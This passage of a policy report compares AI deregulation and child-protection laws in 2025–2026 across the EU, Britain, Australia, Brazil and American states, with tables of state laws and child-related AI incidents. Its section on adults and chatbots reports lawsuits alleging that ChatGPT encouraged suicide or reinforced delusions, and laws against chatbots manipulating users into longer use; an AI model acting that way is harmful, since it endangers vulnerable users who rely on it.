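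The figure does not measure whether children are sleeping better, being bullied less or safer, which is the hardest of the four tests of survival. The regulator has commissioned independent researchers to study such outcomes over at least two years. Their work will be difficult because the ban began across Australia on the same day, leaving no region without it for comparison.

### Brazil

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024. Like the EU's AI Act, it would set duties according to risk. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had not voted on the bill when a campaign to protect children online took priority over it.

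In August 2025 a Brazilian video-maker known as Felca published a long video about influencers who profited from sexualised images of children. Tens of millions of people watched it. Within weeks the Chamber and the Senate approved a children's bill that had been in Congress since 2022, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it on 17 September. The law, called the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, extends a 1990 children's rights law to apps, games and websites that minors are likely to use. It requires under-16s' accounts to be linked to a parent's, bans paid "loot boxes" (random prizes) in games aimed at minors, and bars providers of adult content from relying on users' own statements of their age. Companies risk fines of up to R$50 million per violation. The law took effect in March 2026.

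Brazil is the weakest of the four comparisons because it did not withdraw or postpone any AI rules. Its children's law moved faster than a broader bill, but it did not survive deregulation in the sense used here. The 1988 constitution also influenced the statute, as it requires the state, society and the family to give children's rights "absolute priority". Explanations of the American case include no constitutional duty of that kind.

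### What American law cannot explain

| Place | General AI rules | Protection of children |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | High-risk duties postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 | Ban on AI systems that make CSAM from December 2026; wider CSAM regulation still under negotiation in May 2026 |
| Britain | No AI bill in the May 2026 programme; international agreement to come first | Offence on CSAM tools enacted in April 2026; new powers over children's social media use |
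| Australia | Mandatory guardrails dropped in December 2025 | Under-16 social media ban from December 2025; chatbot codes from March 2026 |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; Chamber had not voted by September 2025 | Digital statute signed in September 2025, in force from March 2026 |

*Table 10. General AI rules and child protection in four jurisdictions.*

Federalism cannot explain these cases. In America, child protection often survived as a carve-out that left state laws alone, and governors and state legislators defended it partly to preserve their own powers. In Britain, no comparable group of states was resisting the government's plans for AI. The EU, by contrast with America, based the omnibus on its power to harmonise the single market and made the nudification ban a uniform rule for the whole Union. The same legislature gave European companies later deadlines and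 a new prohibition, and did not have to choose between uniform rules and protection for children.

American free-speech doctrine, which allows limits on minors that judges would reject for adults, does not explain the pattern either. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so British legislators did not need to mention children to keep a law from being struck down. The EU protects freedom of expression, but the omnibus describes both its bans as justified interferences with that freedom, including the ban that protects adults. Australia's constitution implies a freedom of political communication, which is narrower than the First Amendment. Reddit relied on that freedom when it challenged the under-16 ban in December 2025, after the ban had taken effect.

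The doctrine may still explain the form of American laws. European and British legislators could ban nudification tools regardless of the victim's age, while Minnesota's attempt to do so is still being litigated.

Party politics is also a poor explanation. A Republican administration wrote the American carve-out, but Labour governed Britain, the Labor Party governed Australia, and a left-wing president signed Brazil's statute. All of these governments wanted AI investment, and at least the American and British ones put off general rules partly because they feared discouraging it.

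Some of the similarity among the four places comes from governments copying one another and reacting to the same companies, so they are not independent tests. The Grok scandal spread through one global platform, and British ministers were considering restrictions on children's social media after Australia had shown that a government could pass a ban. Britain's offence on CSAM tools and Brazil's statute are better evidence that the pattern can arise separately, because the British bill predated the Grok scandal and the Brazilian one began in 2022.

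## Which AI harms the laws of 2025 and 2026 cover and which they miss

The EU's 2026 omnibus postponed the duties on software that screens job applicants and banned AI systems that make CSAM. American states made a similar choice across hundreds of separate bills. Between 2023 and 2025, many outlawed sexual images made with AI, and in 2026 they turned to chatbots. Colorado, the only state to pass a broad law against discrimination by algorithms, repealed it before it took effect.

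### How the trackers count

Published counts of state AI laws differ by about a factor of two. For 2025, the Transparency Coalition (2025) counted 73 by late October, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 144, and *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives 159. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each compiler counts as an AI law. MultiState's total includes 27 laws that impose no duty on anyone, such as one creating a study group in Mississippi.

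Compilers also sort the bills differently, which affects how prominent children appear. The National Conference of State Legislatures sorts mainly by field. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) reports that 13.3 per cent of the 1,033 bills the Conference tracked in 2025 concerned health, 12.5 per cent government use and 10.6 per cent education. The Conference had categories for elections (4.5 per cent) and CSAM (3.0 per cent) but none for chatbots.

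Gluck and colleagues kept a shorter list of 210 bills that could affect private companies. They left out changes to criminal law, so their figures exclude bans on making CSAM with AI. The tracker in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) also leaves out deepfakes, elections, education and government use. Lists like these miss much of what states enact, since 67 of the 144 laws in MultiState's list concern deepfakes.

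*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) has the most useful classification by harm, covering 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025. Hayden works for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns on children's technology, and wanted to show that state laws are not the chaotic patchwork the White House describes. A law can fall into more than one of his categories. Table 11 shows his counts of enacted laws next to the shares of bills in the shorter list.

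| Harm | Laws enacted, 2023–2025 | Share of 210 company-related bills, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | 30, in 23 states | Left out |
| Sexual deepfakes of identifiable people | 29, in 22 states | Left out where criminal |
| CSAM | 26, in 23 states | Left out |
| Automated decisions and discrimination | 26, in 14 states | 11.7%, and a further 9.6% on employment |
| Chatbots | 10, in 8 states | 3.8% |
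| Data privacy | 5, in 5 states | 1.7% |
| Catastrophic risk | 2, in California and New York | 2.9% on frontier models |

*Table 11. State AI laws and bills by harm, from Hayden and from Gluck and colleagues.*

The largest group of these laws covers election deepfakes and has nothing to do with children. These laws protect candidates, so the legislators who voted for them were among the likely victims. Adults also got nearly as much protection as children from laws on AI-generated sexual images. Self-interest and disgust both seem able to get a narrow law passed.

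The 26 laws on automated decisions are weaker than one might expect from their number. They include rules for government agencies, a ban on landlords using AI to decide rental terms, and a Colorado law that promotes AI translation of public services. Across all 276 laws, Hayden found only 33 that placed specific duties on companies developing or using AI.

### The chatbot wave of 2026

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by Babwah Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, 14 of which states had enacted by 1 July. Republicans controlled the government in eight of the states that passed these laws and Democrats in six. California's SB 1119 followed in September, and in October the Associated Press reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that New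 York was adding tighter limits to its 2025 law.

Chatbot bills also seem to have passed more often than other AI bills. Babwah Brennen counted 109 new AI laws of every kind by July, and Engine put the number of AI bills that year at more than 1,500. That means about 7 per cent of AI bills passed, against roughly 13 per cent of chatbot bills. The comparison mixes two trackers, so only the direction of the difference is fairly reliable.

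Broad bills against AI discrimination did far worse. Legislators introduced dozens in 2025, and Babwah Brennen and colleagues report that every one failed. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Some states did add rules on automated decisions by amending older privacy laws. Connecticut, for example, gave consumers a right to opt out of certain automated decisions and required companies to assess their impact.

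States kept passing narrow protections for adults in 2026. At least six new laws restricted how health insurers use AI, for instance by requiring a qualified person to approve a denial of treatment. Connecticut and Nebraska limited the use of AI to set prices. Illinois passed SB 315 on catastrophic risk, and Connecticut copied only the protection for whistleblowers.

Most measures on AI in employment are still bills. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which the Californian legislature passed in 2026. The bill would prohibit employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based solely on an automated system's output, a ban no other state has. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to corroborate the result, and the worker could ask what data the system had used. In mid-September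 the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's SB 205 was the boldest attempt to deal with discrimination by algorithms. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire, insure or house them. It required both the companies that built these systems and those that used them to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". A bank that scored loan applicants with AI, for example, would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact in writing and tell applicants about the system. The developer had to publish the system's known risks.

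Jared Polis, the state's Democratic governor, signed the bill in May 2024 with a letter asking legislators to rework it. He worried that it would hamper new technology and said he would prefer a federal law. The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the date to 30 June 2026.

Before that date the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the act, and a court order paused enforcement. On 14 May Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced the act. According to Engine, the new law drops the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, and relies on notice and disclosure instead. It takes effect in January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

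A rejected applicant will therefore learn that software influenced the decision, but the lender no longer has to check beforehand whether the software treats some groups worse. Civil rights law still forbids such discrimination, but it is hard to prove because one rejected applicant cannot see the pattern across thousands of applications. Impact assessments were meant to reveal that pattern.

In the same session, Colorado's legislature passed a chatbot law that makes companies estimate their users' ages. Legislators were willing to impose this new duty on AI companies to protect minors, within months of removing one that protected borrowers, tenants and job applicants of every age.

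Two things besides the mention of children could explain this. The 2024 act covered every employer, hospital and insurer that used AI for important decisions, so it had many more opponents than a law on chatbots. The FTC's 1978 advertising proposal failed partly for the same reason. The subject had also become partisan. Babwah Brennen and colleagues attribute part of the retreat to the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes, which made the phrase "algorithmic discrimination" hard for Republicans to support.

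A bill's breadth may affect how much resistance it meets more than its subject does. Babwah Brennen and colleagues observed that in 2025 legislators also moved from comprehensive to narrow laws on privacy, cryptocurrency and children's online safety. A sweeping children's bill might have met some of the same resistance as Colorado's act, as the California chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 did.

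### What reported harm to children looks like

If legislators followed the evidence, their laws would match the harms found in recorded incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best such record for children. It collects 1,331 publicly reported cases in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly could have. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, supplied 1,143 of them, and the rest came from two public databases of AI failures, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database.

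Two researchers coded each case independently and then settled their disagreements. Every case received one code for harm to the individual child, where the report allowed it, one for wider harm to society, and one for the failure most directly responsible. The cases cover AI in a broad sense, including video recommendations, robotaxis and voice assistants as well as chatbots.

| Harm to the individual child | Cases | Examples |
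|---|---|---|
| Dignity and representation | 475 | Sexualised images (316), sexual exploitation (131) |
| Psychological | 409 | Compulsive use (79), self-harm (69) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Surveillance, wrongful discipline, manipulation by a chatbot |
| Physical injury and health | 85 | Accidents, dangerous instructions |
| Privacy | 75 | Leaked images, recordings kept without consent |
| Other categories | 40 | Financial loss, misinformation |
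| Not coded | 112 | Too little detail in the report |

*Table 12. Individual harms in 1,331 child-related AI incidents, from Jiao and colleagues.*

Sexual images and exploitation make up 447 cases, a third of the total, so the many laws on CSAM and deepfakes match the most common reported harm. The argument for putting chatbots next is weaker. The failure that best fits companion chatbots is a design that leads users to trust or depend on a machine as if it were a person, and this was the main cause in 146 cases, or 11 per cent. That figure is a rough guide to chatbot harm and probably too low, because chatbots can also do harm in other ways, for example by discussing sex with a child who never became attached to them.

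The most common type of failure, with 398 cases, was the use of a system in a setting where it broke ordinary expectations about children's safety or age. Only 196 cases came mainly from a technical fault in the model. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models before release will miss much of the harm, and want schools and other institutions that adopt AI to assess it as well.

These numbers reflect what gets reported. Journalists are more likely to write about a girl whose classmates faked nude pictures of her than about a boy who slowly stopped seeing his friends. One company's scandal can produce many entries, and the sources are mostly in English. On a sample of 150 cases, the coders also scored only 0.67 for causes and 0.73 for harms on a standard measure of agreement, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. Journalists and legislators probably respond to the same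 vivid cases, so a match between reported harms and the laws is weaker evidence of good priorities than it appears.

### Children whom the chatbot laws miss

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues point out that nobody had to confirm the alert before officers responded. They also cite a face recognition system that wrongly marked a student as a truant, and no chatbot law would have helped either student.

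Schools are adopting such systems quickly, and some states pay for them. Hayden found 46 laws on AI and education, but most fund courses, set up committees or call on schools to write a policy. By the end of 2025 only two states had directly regulated how schools use AI, and neither state's rule covers weapons detectors. Nevada forbade schools to replace counsellors, psychologists and social workers with AI, and Colorado required consent before a school could process face recognition data from tools used in lessons.

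This gap seems to exist because the laws would regulate schools. Laws on school surveillance would bind officials who bought the system to keep children safe, and parents frightened of shootings may well support those officials. When a product sold as child protection harms a child, there is no outside company that everyone can blame. Federal pressure does not explain the gap, since Trump's order exempted a state's own purchase and use of AI from the law his advisers were to propose.

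Automated decisions by public bodies can hurt children who never appear in the data. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay large sums. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a risk-scoring algorithm that used nationality as one factor helped choose which parents to investigate. Their children suffered debt, eviction and family breakdown. An incident database that looks for harmed minors could easily miss such a case, because the system misjudged an adult. Colorado's original act covered government services, so it came closer to covering this kind of harm than any chatbot law.

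### Adults and chatbots

Adults in distress use chatbots too. Hayden cites a clinic's survey in which more than a third of American adults said they used one every week for mental health support. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to over a million people and over half a million respectively.

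OpenAI did not divide the figures by age, but numbers of that size must include many adults. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused harm. Some of these people would have been suicidal without it, and some may have found it helpful. Lawsuits describe the alleged harm more clearly, but they don't show how common it is. Two legal groups brought seven suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, and six concerned adults. Several of the suits alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a suicide or reinforced a delusion.

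In the 12 state companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, the crisis protocols cover users of any age, but the rules against emotional manipulation and rewards for longer use mostly protect only minors. A chatbot can therefore plead with a 19-year-old not to log off, even where the company would have to protect a 17-year-old from this.

This difference is partly justified, because adults are entitled to choose a flattering companion, and a state that restricted what a chatbot may tell them would find the law harder to defend in court. But someone in a psychotic episode is in no position to make that choice. If the laws were based on vulnerability, more of them would take account of the user's condition as well as age.

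Older people are another vulnerable group with few AI laws written specifically to protect them. They are much more likely than others to fall for AI phone scams, yet Hayden found only two laws aimed directly at deepfakes in telemarketing and phone fraud, in California and Texas. General fraud laws already cover the scammers, which is a fair reason not to write new ones. The same reasoning applies equally to discrimination by algorithm, but 23 states still updated the CSAM laws they already had.

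### Did chatbot bills push out the others?

These gaps do not show that concern for children crowded out action on other harms, because the neglected bills could have failed for unrelated reasons. The dates suggest that they did. The comprehensive discrimination bills all failed in 2025, when only 3.8 per cent of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked concerned chatbots. The surge in chatbot bills came a year later.

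In Connecticut, too, the broad AI bill failed before child safety rules passed. SB 2, which covered high-risk AI, shrank to a transparency measure in 2025 and still did not become law. In 2026 the legislature passed SB 5, a narrower act that includes chatbot and youth safety rules.

The totals for 2026 give more support to crowding out. States had passed 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 a year earlier. Of the 2026 laws, 14 concerned companion chatbots, compared with almost none in 2025, so the number of other AI laws fell by about a fifth. However, Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular session in even years, and some other legislatures meet for less time before an election. The missing and shorter sessions could account for much of the fall.

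Federal threats may account for more of it. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the possible loss of broadband money led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation. Babwah Brennen found that states without a new AI law by July stood to receive an average of $921 million of that money, compared with $742 million for states with one. But he calculated that California alone would reverse that difference once it passed a law, which it did in September.

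He also suspects that the December order influenced which subjects states chose, by showing them that child safety and data centres were safer to legislate on. Both became priorities. If he is right, the exception for children not only preserved existing laws but also drew new ones towards the exempt subjects and away from those that might attract a lawsuit. His evidence is thin, as he partly concedes, because both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. States had passed 28 laws on data centres by July, compared with 27 a year before, although the new ones were stricter.

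Other harms were also getting little attention before chatbots became a political issue, so competition from another cause isn't needed to explain their neglect. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. The committees gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, discussed the risks briefly, and only partly covered those that researchers consider important.

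### Public worry and legislators' time

Crowding out is more plausible if people can worry about only so much. The psychologist Elke Weber called this the "finite pool of worry" in work on climate change in the 2000s. On this view, when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Sisco et al., 2023) tested this during Covid-19 and found that people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. People who worried more about Covid-19 tended to worry more about climate change too.

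Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar idea about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Critics of catastrophic-risk campaigns often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias. To test this, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, registering their predictions beforehand. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

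Headlines about AI catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. However, the experiments measured the effect of a few headlines on one occasion, not of years of news coverage. They also did not test whether stories about children and chatbots reduce concern about biased hiring, although the result makes that less likely.

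Polls also show that people worry about several AI harms at once. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, just over half of American adults were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions, and about as many were highly concerned about job losses. Larger shares worried about impersonation and the misuse of personal information. Privacy ranks high among the public's concerns by this measure, but only catastrophic risk has fewer state laws in Table 11. The public's order of concern therefore does not explain legislators' priorities.

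Time is a better candidate for the scarce resource. A committee can hear only so many bills, and a sponsor can fight for only a few, even if they care about all of them. California offers a small test, because two of its legislators worked on both chatbots and automated decisions in 2025. Steve Padilla wrote the chatbot law SB 243 and also SB 420, which would have required impact assessments for high-risk automated decisions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the chatbot bill AB 1064 and also AB 1018, which would have let people opt out of such decisions and required outside audits. Both chatbot bills reached the governor that autumn, but the other two had each passed only one chamber.

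Padilla and Bauer-Kahan may have used their influence on the bills that could pass, or business groups may have fought the automated decision bills harder because those would have affected far more companies. One session isn't enough evidence to distinguish these explanations. But in 2026 the same legislature passed both SB 1119 on chatbots and the No Robo Bosses Act, so work on one subject did not prevent work on the other.
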